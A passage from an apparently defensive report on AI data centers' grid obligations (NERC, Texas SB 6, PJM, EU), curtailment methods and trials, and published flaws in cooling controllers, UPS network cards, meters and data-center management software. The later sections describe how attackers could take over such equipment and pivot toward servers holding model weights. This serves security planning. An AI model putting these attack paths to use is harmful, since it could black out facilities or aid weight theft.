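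Action 1 needs no live link, but it too sends sensitive information out of the campus. Planners should collect the site's UPS settings, protection settings, expected changes in load, and purpose, including the split between AI training, inference (running finished models) and other uses. They need this information to predict how the site will behave in a fault, but it would also help a spy interpret the power readings.

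#### Are the actions mandatory?

NERC states in the alert that the actions are not mandatory and that nobody will face penalties for failing to take them. Recipients did have to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3.

Much of the coverage missed this distinction. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* carries the headline that NERC "mandates action." MRO's *NERC to Host FAQ Webinar on Level 3 Computational Load Alert Requirements* (2026) describes the alert as requiring recipients to implement the actions, and NERC (2026) itself wrote in a July update that they "must implement" them. *Large Load Development*, from Texas RE, the reliability body for Texas, correctly calls the actions recommendations. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* (2026) also gets this right and calls the alert a bridge to formal standards, which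 is probably the best way to understand it. A utility that expects a binding rule within a year or two has good reason to write these actions into its contracts now.

NERC appears not to have published a summary of the August responses by early December 2026, so it is unclear how many utilities have acted, although NERC did ask for this information. Owners of transmission lines had to say whether they already followed actions 4 and 6 and, if they planned to, in which year. Grid operators had to answer the same about action 7. The best available evidence is the responses to the earlier Level 2 alert. NERC concluded from them that utilities and operators generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads. Many were waiting for their regional grid operator to act.

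The first binding standards are close to adoption. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that they had passed their final ballot in October and would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or higher. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator, FERC, in November. In August, Wharton outlined NERC's drafts, which covered connection requirements and modeling data. He listed no requirement for a live control link.

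### Texas

Texas has gone further than NERC on cutting load. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets the threshold for large loads at 75 megawatts and allows the state's utility commission to lower it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, uses the same figure. According to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), ERCOT counts all the facilities at a single site together, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

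The part of the law that people call remote disconnection, or a "kill switch," concerns firm load shed, the last step in a grid emergency, when ERCOT orders utilities to cut off customers who expect uninterrupted service. For large loads that connect after December 31, 2025, the utility must have a procedure for curtailing the site during firm load shed, and the necessary equipment must be in place before the site connects. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous legal blog, also lists curtailment on ERCOT's order as a duty under the law.

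The law requires that someone be able to cut the load but does not specify how. A utility could open its own breaker in the substation, with no link to the campus. It could also signal the campus to shed its own load, which would be gentler on the equipment and let the site keep its cooling running. For a campus concerned about intruders, this choice probably matters more than the law.

The commission has written the detailed rules in parts. By April 2026, when ERCOT (2026) published a company's comments on related planning rules, the commission had already adopted a rule for large loads that share a site with an existing power plant. On March 12, 2026, it published a draft of the main connection standards and took comments until April 17. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of that draft, describes fees, financial guarantees and disclosures. A developer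 would have to disclose its backup generators' fuel, permitted running hours and time to reach full output. The summary mentions no requirements for telemetry or breaker control. A campus that connects in December 2026 therefore has to be curtailable by law, but most details of the data and control link are left to ERCOT's protocols and the campus's agreement with its utility.

#### How readings reach ERCOT

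Most ordinary customers communicate with ERCOT through their transmission company or a qualified scheduling entity, according to Knowt's *ERCOT Nodal Operating Guides*, a set of study notes on the operator's rules. A qualified scheduling entity is a company that handles a customer's dealings with ERCOT, including market bids.

A terminal at the site's substation usually sends each reading to the utility or the scheduling company, commonly over DNP3. The recipient then passes it to ERCOT over ICCP, a protocol for exchanging data between control centers. These readings typically refresh every two to ten seconds.

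The data a campus must send depends on what it has agreed to do. If it only buys power, the utility can measure, at the connection, most of what ERCOT needs (power, voltage and breaker positions). If the campus registers as a Load Resource, a customer that ERCOT pays to be ready to cut its use, its scheduling company must also report the maximum and minimum power the site could use. ERCOT may also need the status of any relay at the site that drops load automatically when the grid's frequency falls.

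ERCOT has more influence over a *controllable* load resource because its market software sets the resource's consumption, usually every five minutes, much as it sets a power plant's output. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) lists a provisional version among the new options in Texas for large sites that can be flexible. Developers are often desperate to connect early, so this option could do more to bring live control links into AI campuses than any emergency rule.

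The connection agreement specifies who owns the terminal at the site boundary. The utility commonly owns the terminal, meter and breaker in its substation, and the customer owns everything behind them. A scheduling company may also need a gateway on the customer's side to read the site's controllers and deliver dispatch instructions. This gateway deserves more attention than the utility's terminal because it is more likely to be connected to the facility network.

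### PJM and the European Union

PJM relies much more on advance notice. It pays many kinds of customers to be ready to reduce their use, usually through companies that recruit them and pass on its orders. On July 3, 2026, it issued its first notices at 11:00 for customers who need one or two hours to respond (PJM, 2026). At 13:00 it called on customers who can respond within 30 minutes. PJM expected its orders to reduce use by about 6,100 megawatts on July 2 and about 5,000 on July 3. It later uses meter data to check whether customers complied. With half an hour's notice, a message to a person is enough, so a campus could take part without an automatic link.

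Emergency powers have extended curtailment to data centers that never signed up for it. PA Environment Daily's *Utility Dive* (2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, the US Department of Energy allowed utilities in PJM's area to curtail data centers that could switch to backup generators. The order covered a three-day hot spell when many power plants were down for maintenance. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) lists a similar federal order among PJM's successes during a July heat wave.

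The European Union's Demand Connection Code (2016) requires new sites connected directly to the transmission grid to be capable of remote disconnection when the grid operator requires it. The operator decides how quickly a site must disconnect and publishes the technical standards for exchanging data. A site also needs the operator's permission to install equipment that reconnects it automatically. The code is stricter than PJM's practice and covers more sites than the Texas law because it has no 75-megawatt threshold. But it too does not specify the design of the link, so a national operator could use its own breaker or require a connection to the customer's controls.

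### The external flows

The last column shows whether a flow needs a connection to the facility network.

| Flow | Kind | Usual channel | Timing | Status in late 2026 | Facility network needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total power, voltage, breaker positions at the connection | Measurement out | Utility terminal, often DNP3, then ICCP | 2–10 seconds | Normal utility practice | No |
| UPS and generator status, power the site could give up | Measurement out | Site controllers to utility or scheduling company | Seconds | Depends on the agreement; ERCOT requires some of it from Load Resources | Usually, but data can flow one way |
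| Fault recordings | Measurement out | File transfer | After a disturbance | NERC alert, not mandatory | No, if the utility has its own recorder |
| UPS settings and planned use of the site | Documents out | Forms and model files | Before connection and after changes | NERC alert, not mandatory | No |
| Emergency instruction | Instruction in | Telephone or SCADA | Minutes | NERC alert, not mandatory | No, if staff take the call |
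| PJM load reduction | Instruction in | Company that recruited the customer | 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice | In use, for customers who sign up | No |
| ERCOT dispatch of controllable loads | Instruction in | ICCP to scheduling company, then site gateway | About every 5 minutes | In use, for customers who sign up | Yes, for an automatic response |
| Texas firm load shed | Breaker command or instruction in | Utility SCADA | Minutes | Law, for loads of 75 MW or more connecting after 2025 | No, if the utility opens its own breaker |
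| EU remote disconnection | Breaker command | Set by the grid operator | Set by the grid operator | Law, for new sites on the transmission grid | No, if the operator uses its own breaker |

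## How does a campus cut its power use when ordered to?

A campus can reduce the power it takes from the grid in three ways. The campus or its utility can open a breaker to cut off part of the site. The campus can run its computers on batteries or its own generators. Or it can slow or pause computing jobs. Only the third requires the order to affect the AI computers, so a campus that relies on breakers or generators can obey a grid operator without any link from the grid toward the model weights.

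Developers often plan to combine several methods. *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes projects that combine redundant power supplies, on-site generation, batteries and load-management software. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists similar methods in announcing an alliance to promote flexible data centers. Emerald AI makes software that adjusts computing to grid conditions. The alliance started with 18 members, according to Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*.

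Campuses agree to cut their power use mainly to get a faster grid connection. Planners usually assume that a data center will need full power even on the grid's worst day, and the lines and power plants for that can take years to build. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) cites estimates that the US could add up to 100 gigawatts of data centers without building many new lines or power plants if those data centers cut their use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year, or about 2% of the time.

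### Shedding 250 megawatts in 30 minutes

Suppose a grid operator orders a one-gigawatt campus to shed 250 megawatts within 30 minutes, leaving it a limit of 750 megawatts. Texas sets the same deadline for large data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) describes three messages sent to these sites in order: a notice to get ready, an instruction to cut load or switch to backup power, and a notice that normal operation can resume.

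The utility's control room can open a breaker in the utility's own substation without sending an order through the campus's networks, but cutting the right amount is difficult. A single breaker for the whole campus would cut a gigawatt, four times what the operator asked for. If eight feeders carry 125 megawatts each, opening two of them cuts 250 megawatts, and campus staff could do that at the switchgear after a phone call.

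The racks on those two feeders would then run on their UPS, usually for only a few minutes. After that, their jobs would crash unless generators had started or staff had already saved and stopped the work. A training run that spans the whole campus would probably stop everywhere, because its processors work in lockstep. The campus's power use could then fall by much more than 250 megawatts.

Generators avoid this problem. About 84 generators of 3 megawatts each could carry a 250-megawatt load. As their controllers raise their output, the campus takes less from the grid while the computers use as much power as before. Batteries could also do it, but supplying 250 megawatts for three hours takes 750 megawatt-hours, while a UPS that can carry the same load for five minutes stores only about 21. All the commands stay on the facility network, and a person can start the process after a phone call.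 Fuel and air-quality permits limit how often a campus can use its generators this way.

To slow or pause jobs, the new limit has to reach the job scheduler or the software that sets the GPUs' power limits. The servers may have to cut their use by more than a quarter. If cooling and electrical losses account for 200 megawatts and do not fall right away, the servers have to go from 800 megawatts to 550:

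250 MW ÷ 800 MW ≈ 31%

Half an hour is normally enough to save a checkpoint of each job that has to stop, pause it, and gradually lower the power limits on the rest. It also gives a person time to read "750 megawatts from 4 to 7 p.m." on one screen and type it into another. Entering the order by hand removes the network connection between the grid and the AI computers, though the person could still mistype the number. The person can also call the grid operator back to check that the order is real.

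A campus that wants an automatic response could send the limit over a dedicated wire. Industrial equipment has long represented measurements as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If 4 milliamps means zero and 20 means a gigawatt, the new limit is:

4 mA + 16 mA × (750 MW ÷ 1,000 MW) = 16 mA

A small device on the computer side would read the current and give the limit to the scheduler. A one-way gateway could carry the same limit along with its start and end times. Neither method needs a reply, because the utility's meter shows whether the campus complied. The current can't carry a password, a program or a file, but an intruder on the grid side could still send a false limit and slow the campus down. The device should therefore require a person's approval before it applies an unusually low limit.

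### The same cut within seconds

A person is too slow if the grid needs the 250-megawatt cut within five seconds, for example after a large power plant fails. Ordinary grid links, which refresh every few seconds, may also be too slow, so the campus has to detect the problem itself. A relay at the campus can measure the drop in the grid's frequency and open two feeders in a fraction of a second. It acts without a message from outside, using settings that the utility and the campus have agreed on in advance.

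The same relay could switch part of the load to batteries. If the generators need a minute to take over, the batteries have to supply about 4.2 megawatt-hours, well within the capacity of a five-minute UPS. The capacitors that smooth power inside a rack store far too little energy for this.

Slowing the jobs is harder. There is no time to save checkpoints, so the only option is to lower the GPUs' power limits immediately. The relay could close a hardwired contact that means "go to the preset limit," with the limit already stored on the computer side. This signal has only two states, so it carries even less information than the current in the 30-minute example. But the limit has to be applied to hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once, which is difficult, so batteries are probably the better choice at this speed.

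The best argument for an automatic link is that adjustments can be frequent, rather than that they must be very fast. Under ERCOT's dispatch of controllable loads, someone would otherwise have to retype a limit every five minutes all day. Even then, the campus mostly needs to receive one number, which can arrive over a network that does not reach the scheduler.

### Trials of power-flexible computing

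Emerald AI and its partners have published results from three trials on real GPU clusters. All three involved DCFlex, a program on flexible data centers run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization. Colangelo and colleagues report the Phoenix trial, and *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports the other two.

| | Phoenix | London | Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago |
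|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 256 A100 GPUs | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 130 kW | 80 H100 GPUs and 60 kW at each site |
| Cut | 25% | 10–40% | Ashburn GPUs limited to 375 watts each |
| Speed | 15 minutes | 30% in 40 seconds, 40% in about a minute | 15 minutes |
| Duration | 3 hours | Up to 10 hours | 3 hours |
| Effect on jobs | All stayed within their permitted slowdown | Top-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed | Average wait for a reply to begin rose by about 30 ms in Ashburn |

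In Phoenix, the researchers labeled each job with the slowdown it could tolerate over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. Emerald AI's Conductor software then chose between lowering GPU power limits, pausing jobs and giving jobs fewer GPUs. It posted the new limits to a shared data store, and a program on each server read and applied them. Jobs saved a checkpoint before they stopped. Conductor made every requested cut in 33 experiments with 212 jobs. However, the slowdown rules were fairly generous, since they let every training and fine-tuning job slow down by 25% or 50%.

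The London trial was harder because Conductor had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent it 22 events, some with no warning. One replayed a sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019. The events included more than 200 power targets, and Conductor met all of them. It protected the important jobs by slowing or delaying the others.

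These are good results, but the London cluster used about 1/7,700 as much power as a one-gigawatt campus. Both clusters also ran a mixture of jobs, so Conductor could always slow less important ones. A campus that devotes most of its GPUs to one training run has to slow or stop that run. In Phoenix, moderate power limits slowed the initial training of models more than they slowed fine-tuning or inference. The method therefore probably suits a cloud provider with many customers better than a developer running one large training job. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software.

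#### How the grid signal reached the scheduler

In Phoenix, Conductor received grid data through an API from the forecasting company Amperon and could start, stop and check jobs through the cluster's job-management service. In London, the grid partners entered orders in a remote portal, and Conductor acted on them through Slurm, a widely used scheduler. In both trials, information from an outside company led to automatic changes on the AI servers.

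Neither Amperon nor National Grid could read model weights this way. An intruder would first have to take control of Conductor. They could then start a new job, which might be able to read the same files as existing jobs unless the operator had restricted its access. Software that only has to reduce power could work with narrower permissions, such as pausing and resuming jobs and changing power limits.

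Data also flows out. In Phoenix, Conductor got its readings of GPU power and job speed from Weights & Biases, a service developers use to track training runs. Those readings link power use to particular jobs, which a grid meter cannot do.

Each order in the London trial consisted of a power target, a start time, a duration and a rate of change. A person could have typed these in when there were several minutes' notice, but not when power had to be cut in 40 seconds. Williams and colleagues expect large sites to need coordinated control of computing, cooling and facility power. That would probably mean more links between the facility systems and the AI computers.

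#### Moving work to another site

The trial in Ashburn and Chicago tested whether a second data center could take over work from the first. After the Ashburn GPUs slowed, a load balancer, which distributes users' requests, detected the slower replies and sent more requests to Chicago. About 10% of the traffic moved, and power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kilowatts. The load balancer needed no grid signal because it responded only to delays.

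This method requires a copy of the model at both sites, so a developer with secret weights would have to protect both sites against theft. That did not matter in the trial, where a testing tool generated the requests and the model was Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights are public.

### The Crusoe decision in Texas

The trials involved partial cuts, but Texas regulators have required some AI data centers to be able to disconnect completely. Crusoe, a data center developer, is building the Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle with Google. Two of the campus's data centers, of 265 and 260 megawatts, are to share a grid connection with an existing 265.5-megawatt wind farm. Under Senate Bill 6, this arrangement needed approval from the state's utility commission.

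The commission voted 5–0 to approve the first data center on April 23, 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*), and approved the second in late July. In a grid emergency, each data center must stop drawing grid power within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, without payment, and the wind farm must make all its output available to the grid, according to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case.

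Crusoe argued that an AI data center can't shut down that fast. It told the commission that it needed at least an hour to avoid "cascading hardware failures across server clusters" and the loss of computing work "that cannot be recovered," according to Latitude Media. The commission answered that ERCOT's needs "override any individualized concerns" about hardware. It regarded the danger as a known risk that developers voluntarily accept in return for a faster connection. It made one concession in July, requiring ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable."

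The argument about lost work is fairly weak for training, since a job that saves a checkpoint before it stops loses very little. The software in Phoenix did this routinely. The argument about hardware is harder to judge because none of the trials shut down a whole cluster. Backup power would prevent both problems if it could power the entire site. Chris Talley of GridTracker, quoted in Construction Dive, thinks the order "essentially requires full backup capacity," though he calls this an untested assumption.

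The other dispute was over how much load had to disconnect. Crusoe and Ensign, the company that took over as the electricity customer in March, objected to a total cut of about 525 megawatts at a wind farm half that size. The commission replied that if only the first data center shut down, the second would use the wind power. If the wind farm were producing 200 megawatts, for example, the second data center could use all of it and still take 60 megawatts from the grid, leaving no wind power for other customers.

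A network link to the scheduler is less useful when the campus must disconnect completely. Paused servers still use some power, so the campus has to open a breaker or run entirely on its own supply, whether or not it pauses its jobs. Construction Dive notes that the July order calls for physically opening a breaker if necessary. The order also bars the second data center from paid programs for reducing load, which removes the main commercial reason to let ERCOT adjust its power use every few minutes. The operator can volunteer to respond within 10 minutes instead of 30, which still leaves enough time for a phone call but much less time to save the jobs' work.

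## What flaws have been found in the equipment?

In *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026), Claroty, a company that sells security for industrial and building equipment, announced serious flaws in a Trane controller for cooling equipment and a Vertiv network card for UPS units, both of which data centers use. Both manufacturers had already released fixes. Other researchers have found similar flaws in building management software, power meters and the programs that monitor whole data centers.

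A flaw can give an attacker control of equipment, a foothold, or both. An attacker with control can operate the equipment, for example to turn off a UPS's output. A foothold is a computer on which the attacker can run programs, read stored passwords and contact other machines. Control is enough to shut down a data center, but someone trying to steal model weights through facility equipment needs a foothold, and probably several in a row.

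Public advisories rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and a score of 9 or more counts as critical. The two versions in common use often give different scores. For example, the worst Trane flaw scores 8.1 in version 3 but 9.2 in version 4, according to *CVE-2026-28252* in the CVE Program's public catalog of software flaws. The scores below are from version 3 unless marked "v4."

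### Cooling and building controllers

Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* describes five flaws in the Trane Tracer SC+, which controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning equipment. The worst lets an attacker bypass the login on a remote service that Trane's technicians use for diagnosis and gain root access, which is full control of the controller's operating system. The service is off by default, so the attacker needs a network connection to a controller where someone has enabled it.

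This condition weakens Claroty's warning that the flaws could give an outsider complete control of a building management system (BMS). SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* repeats the warning without mentioning the default setting.

Two of the other flaws require only a connection to the controller's web server. One lets an attacker crash the program that handles web and BACnet traffic (7.5), which would probably cut operators off from the controller. The other reveals the controller's settings and a list of the devices attached to it (5.8). Claroty found that this flaw also allowed communication with those devices. That score is based on a small leak of information and no effect on equipment, so the flaw could be more dangerous to a cooling plant than 5.8 suggests.

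The last two flaws are passwords (6.8) and encryption keys (5.8) that Trane built into the product. The passwords are for Trane's own remote services and are the same in every unit, so anyone who extracts them from one controller has them for all. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-28255* gives the passwords a higher version 4 score of 8.2, which includes a serious risk to the confidentiality of other systems.

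Trane fixed the first three flaws in version 6.3, released on March 1, 2026. It dealt with the passwords by tightening security on its cloud service and told customers about separate measures for the keys. CISA's *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026), published on March 12, reports no known exploitation of the flaws.

#### A dispute over a Honeywell controller

Honeywell and an outside researcher disagree about whether a flaw in the IQ4 building controller matters. NIST's *CVE-2026-3611 Detail* lists it with a severity score of 10.0 (v4), the maximum. The controller requires no login until someone creates a user account, so in its factory state anyone who can reach its web pages can read and change its settings. An attacker who creates the account first can lock out the operators.

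Honeywell apparently plans no patch, according to SecurityWeek's *Honeywell, Researcher Clash Over Impact of Building Controller Vulnerability*. The company argues that trained technicians set up every unit, and that the problem can arise only during installation or if someone deliberately turns security off. It also says a controller in this state cannot operate equipment. Gjoko Krstic, who found the flaw, replied that he had seen installed controllers with no user account and was able to turn off a boiler or a chiller through them. SecurityWeek confirmed that many of these controllers are visible on the internet but did not verify his other claims.

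Honeywell is probably right that a correctly installed controller is safe from this flaw. But a large campus has many controllers, often installed by several contractors, and one missed step is enough to leave a controller exposed. The owner can check for missed steps without waiting for a patch.

An older Honeywell flaw, which Forescout researchers reported in 2022, let someone already on the facility network obtain a controller's credentials (7.1). According to CISA, Honeywell's advice included isolating the part of the network with the controllers.

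#### Building management servers

Flaws in the BMS itself can affect many controllers at once. CISA's *Johnson Controls Metasys Products* (2026) describes a flaw in Metasys, a major BMS product. It lets a remote attacker run commands on a Metasys database, and so change or delete its data. In the CVE Program's *Metasys product command injection vulnerability could allow remote SQL execution*, CISA's analysts rated the technical impact "total" and judged that attackers could automate the attack, though they knew of no exploitation. Johnson Controls released a patch and advised owners to block incoming connections to the database.

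More flaws followed in August 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Johnson Controls security advisory* (2026) lists all versions of Metasys 12 and 13 as affected, but only older versions of 14 and 15. Owners of release 12 or 13 therefore probably have to upgrade to a newer release, which is a much bigger job than installing a patch.

### Building integration platforms

Equipment from different manufacturers often uses different protocols. An integration platform translates between them so that operators can control everything from one place. Tridium, a Honeywell company, makes one of the most widely used platforms, the Niagara Framework. It can connect cooling, lighting, energy management and door security, and sometimes connects the facility network to ordinary business computers.

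Nozomi Networks' *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Tridium Niagara Framework* describes 13 flaws, which Tridium grouped into ten catalog entries. The highest score is 7.7. Nozomi Networks combined two of the flaws, with scores of 4.1 and 7.2, into an attack that gives root access to the device. Each score measures one flaw on its own, so a list sorted by score can hide a combination like this.

The attack works only if the attacker can already intercept traffic on the same network and the owner has set Niagara to send its logs without encryption, which produces a warning on its security screen. An administrator must also open a link that the attacker has prepared. The attacker can then take over the administrator's session, create a hidden account and gain control of the whole device.

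A successful attacker would control equipment and have a good foothold for reaching the many other systems that Niagara communicates with. Tridium has released patches. Researchers had reported flaws in this product line long before, and a 2012 CISA advisory covers all versions of the older Niagara AX known at the time.

### UPS network cards

Many UPS units come without a network connection, and owners add one by buying a separate card. The card is a small computer with its own web server. It reports the state of the UPS, raises alarms and accepts commands.

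Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* describes two flaws in Vertiv's Liebert cards, both with a score of 9.8. The first lets an attacker who can reach the card's web page change its settings without logging in. Claroty used it to replace the password and then log in normally. The second is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a space in memory than the space can hold. An attacker can use it to run code on the card after logging in, which the first flaw makes possible.

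An attacker with access to the card can tell the UPS to turn off its output, which cuts power to everything connected to it. Claroty warns that this could affect an entire data center. Its researchers could not afford a UPS, so they tested a second-hand card with a laboratory power supply. They showed that they could take over the card but did not test this in a data center. If each UPS at a gigawatt campus carried 1 megawatt and had its own card, an attacker would have to reach about 1,000 cards to black out the whole site. But identical cards have the same flaws, so the attacker could mostly repeat the first attack on the rest.

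Vertiv fixed both flaws, and CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* listed the new versions on May 20, 2025. Owners had more than a year to update before Claroty published the technical details.

The cards can also give an intruder a way to attack the computers. According to Claroty, some UPS manufacturers connect their products to virtualization software, which divides a server into several virtual machines, so that the UPS can shut those machines down safely when its batteries run low. Whether an intruder on the card could use this connection to do more than request a shutdown depends on the permissions the owner gave the UPS.

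In 2022, the security company Armis described three flaws in Smart-UPS units from APC, a Schneider Electric brand, and named them TLStorm. Two of them (severity 9.0 each) were in the code that protected the unit's connection to the manufacturer's cloud service. An attacker who intercepted that connection could pose as the service. The third (8.9) was that the units accepted new firmware without checking a digital signature. In a laboratory, Armis made a unit overheat and smoke. Schneider Electric released fixes. Smart-UPS units are far smaller than the main UPS of an AI campus, but an attacker could use the flaws to cause physical damage as well as an outage, and could get in through a connection that the unit itself had opened.

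### Switched power units

Administrators use power distribution units with switched outlets mainly to restart frozen servers remotely. A flaw in a unit's login can therefore let an attacker cut power to the servers plugged into it.

In 2023, researchers at the security company Trellix described five flaws in Dataprobe's iBoot unit. The worst, with a severity score of 9.8, let an attacker bypass the login, and another let an attacker run commands on the unit. Together they gave an attacker control of the outlets and a foothold on the network. Dataprobe released new firmware. Each unit powers only a few devices, so the foothold is probably more useful to an attacker than control of the outlets, especially if the unit is on the same network as the servers' management controllers.

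### Power meters and monitoring software

Most meters cannot open a breaker, but they can still be useful to an intruder. Weidmueller (2026) reported four flaws in two of its energy meters, including one that lets an attacker take over a meter by sending Modbus messages without logging in (severity score 9.8). Firmware version 3.14 fixes all four. *Janitza* (2026), from CERT@VDE, a German center that coordinates reports of flaws in industrial products, describes the same kind of takeover in a Janitza meter and lists the same affected firmware versions. The catalog numbers in Telekom Security's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Janitza UMG 96RM-E* (2025) also match Weidmueller's. The two companies' meters therefore probably share code, so an owner who searches the advisories only for the meter's brand could miss a flaw.

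An intruder who has compromised a meter can read its measurements, which reveal something about training, and falsify them, which could mislead operators or any software that limits power automatically. The intruder can also use the meter to try to reach other devices on the facility network.

The software that collects the readings has flaws too. On December 2, 2026, CERT@VDE's *Advisories* listed flaws in Janitza's GridVis power monitoring software that might let an attacker run code without a login. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Schneider Electric security advisory* (2026) lists five releases of Power Monitoring Expert. The center's list for one week in July, *CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–687)* (2026), includes Schneider Electric's MiCOM Px40 protective relays and Hitachi Energy's e-mesh energy management software. The two Canadian lists give only products and versions,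 so they do not show how serious the flaws are. Relay flaws still deserve a close look because relays can disconnect large parts of a campus.

#### Software for managing whole data centers

CISA's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxture IT Data Center Expert* describes six flaws in a program that collects information from equipment throughout a data center. The worst has a severity score of 10.0 and lets an attacker run commands without a login, but only if the owner has turned on unencrypted web access, which is off by default. Another, scored 8.3, could let an attacker work out the root password from the installation or upgrade files. Version 9.0, which owners had to request from Schneider Electric, fixed all six.

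CISA's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxure Data Center Expert* (2026) describes another flaw, credentials built into version 9.0 and all earlier versions. This flaw is much harder to use because the attacker needs an administrator's login and a feature that is off by default must be turned on. Schneider Electric fixed it in version 9.1, so an owner who had upgraded in July 2025 to remove the first six flaws had to upgrade again in March 2026.

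Sunbird's dcTrack and Power IQ, which also manage data centers, had built-in credentials and a way to bypass the login. Their overall CVSS v4 severity score was 8.4. CISA's *Sunbird DCIM dcTrack and Power IQ* (2025) warns that attackers could gain unauthorized access or steal credentials. At least one of the flaws can be used only by an attacker who is already logged in. Sunbird fixed the flaws in dcTrack 9.2.3 and Power IQ 9.2.1, according to the CVE Program's *Sunbird DCIM dcTrack and Power IQ Use of Hard-coded Credentials*.

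In 2023, Trellix also found four flaws in CyberPower's PowerPanel Enterprise, which manages power equipment across data centers. The flaws had severity scores of up to 7.5 and included built-in credentials and ways to bypass the login. CyberPower fixed them.

Management programs like these are probably the best footholds among the products here. They run on ordinary servers, communicate with hundreds of devices and often store those devices' passwords. An intruder who reads the passwords can take control of the devices, even if the program itself only displays data.

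### Which flaws give control, and which give a foothold?

The last column is a judgment based on what each product does and what the researchers or advisories report.

| Equipment | Access needed first | Highest score | Fix? | Attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trane cooling controller | Network connection; diagnostic service turned on | 8.1 | Yes | Both |
| Honeywell IQ4 controller | Network connection; no user account set up | 10.0 (v4) | No patch planned | Mainly control |
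| Johnson Controls Metasys, January 2026 | Network connection to the database | Impact rated "total" | Yes | Probably both |
| Tridium Niagara | Interception of local traffic; unencrypted logs | 7.7 | Yes | Both |
| Vertiv UPS cards | Connection to the card's web page | 9.8 | Yes | Both |
| APC Smart-UPS (2022) | Interception of the cloud connection, or network access | 9.0 | Yes | Both |
| Dataprobe switched power unit (2023) | Network connection | 9.8 | Yes | Both |
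| Weidmueller and Janitza meters | Ability to send Modbus messages | 9.8 | Yes | Foothold and readings |
| Schneider Electric Data Center Expert | Network connection; unencrypted web access turned on | 10.0 | Yes | Mainly foothold |
| Sunbird dcTrack and Power IQ | A login, for at least one flaw | 8.4 (v4) | Yes | Mainly foothold |
| CyberPower PowerPanel Enterprise (2023) | Network connection | 7.5 | Yes | Both |

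The scores are a poor guide to this difference. Version 4 rates harm to the flawed device and harm to other systems separately. CISA rated the harm to other systems as none for the Vertiv cards, although a card that turns off a UPS also turns off the servers behind it. It gave the same rating to Trane's login flaw, although the controller runs cooling equipment. It rated harm to other systems as high for the Honeywell controller. To know what a flaw could do at a particular site, an owner has to look at what the device controls and which networks it can reach.

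The conditions in the second column matter at least as much as the scores. The full takeovers of the Trane, Niagara and Schneider Electric products each depend on a setting that the manufacturer advises against or leaves off, so a campus can block some of the worst attacks by checking its settings, even before it installs any patches. The Vertiv cards and the meters are more worrying in this respect because ordinary network access was enough to attack them.

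An intruder who controls one of these devices would still have to reach the servers that hold the model weights. Claroty and Nozomi Networks both warn that an intruder could move from these devices to other systems, but neither demonstrated a move into a data center's servers. That move would depend on one of the shared connections, such as a common remote-access host.

### Why the same kinds of flaws keep appearing

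Missing authentication is the most basic cause. Older building protocols were designed without it, and some manufacturers have carried that design over to web pages. Honeywell defends the IQ4 partly by saying it is meant for use on the owner's premises and should not be on the internet. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't protect the device once an intruder controls any other computer on the facility network.

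Built-in passwords are a closely related flaw. Manufacturers probably include them so that a technician or a cloud service can use the same credentials for every unit. The owner usually cannot change them, and an attacker can buy a second-hand unit and study it for months to find them. Products from Trane, Schneider Electric, Sunbird, Weidmueller and Janitza had flaws of this kind in 2025 or 2026.

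Weak web servers are another common cause. Manufacturers put a web server into almost every controller and card so that technicians can configure the equipment from a browser. The Vertiv card used Apache, a standard web server, but the login flaw was in Vertiv's own code behind it. Code written for one manufacturer's product line gets much less outside scrutiny than Apache does. Claroty says that owners usually leave the web page on, so a single mistake in this code can expose the whole device.

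Manufacturers can sign firmware so that devices can refuse altered versions. Without this check, an attacker who reaches the update function can install altered firmware that survives a restart and may hide itself from the owner. TLStorm is the clearest example. The login flaw in the Vertiv cards also gave access to firmware updates, although Claroty does not say whether the cards would have accepted altered firmware.

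#### Why fixes arrive slowly

Manufacturers often need months to produce a fix. According to the security company Tenable's record of its talks with Johnson Controls about three flaws, Tenable was already answering questions in June 2025, and Johnson Controls set December 2025 as its target for a fix. The two companies argued about the severity scores between those dates.

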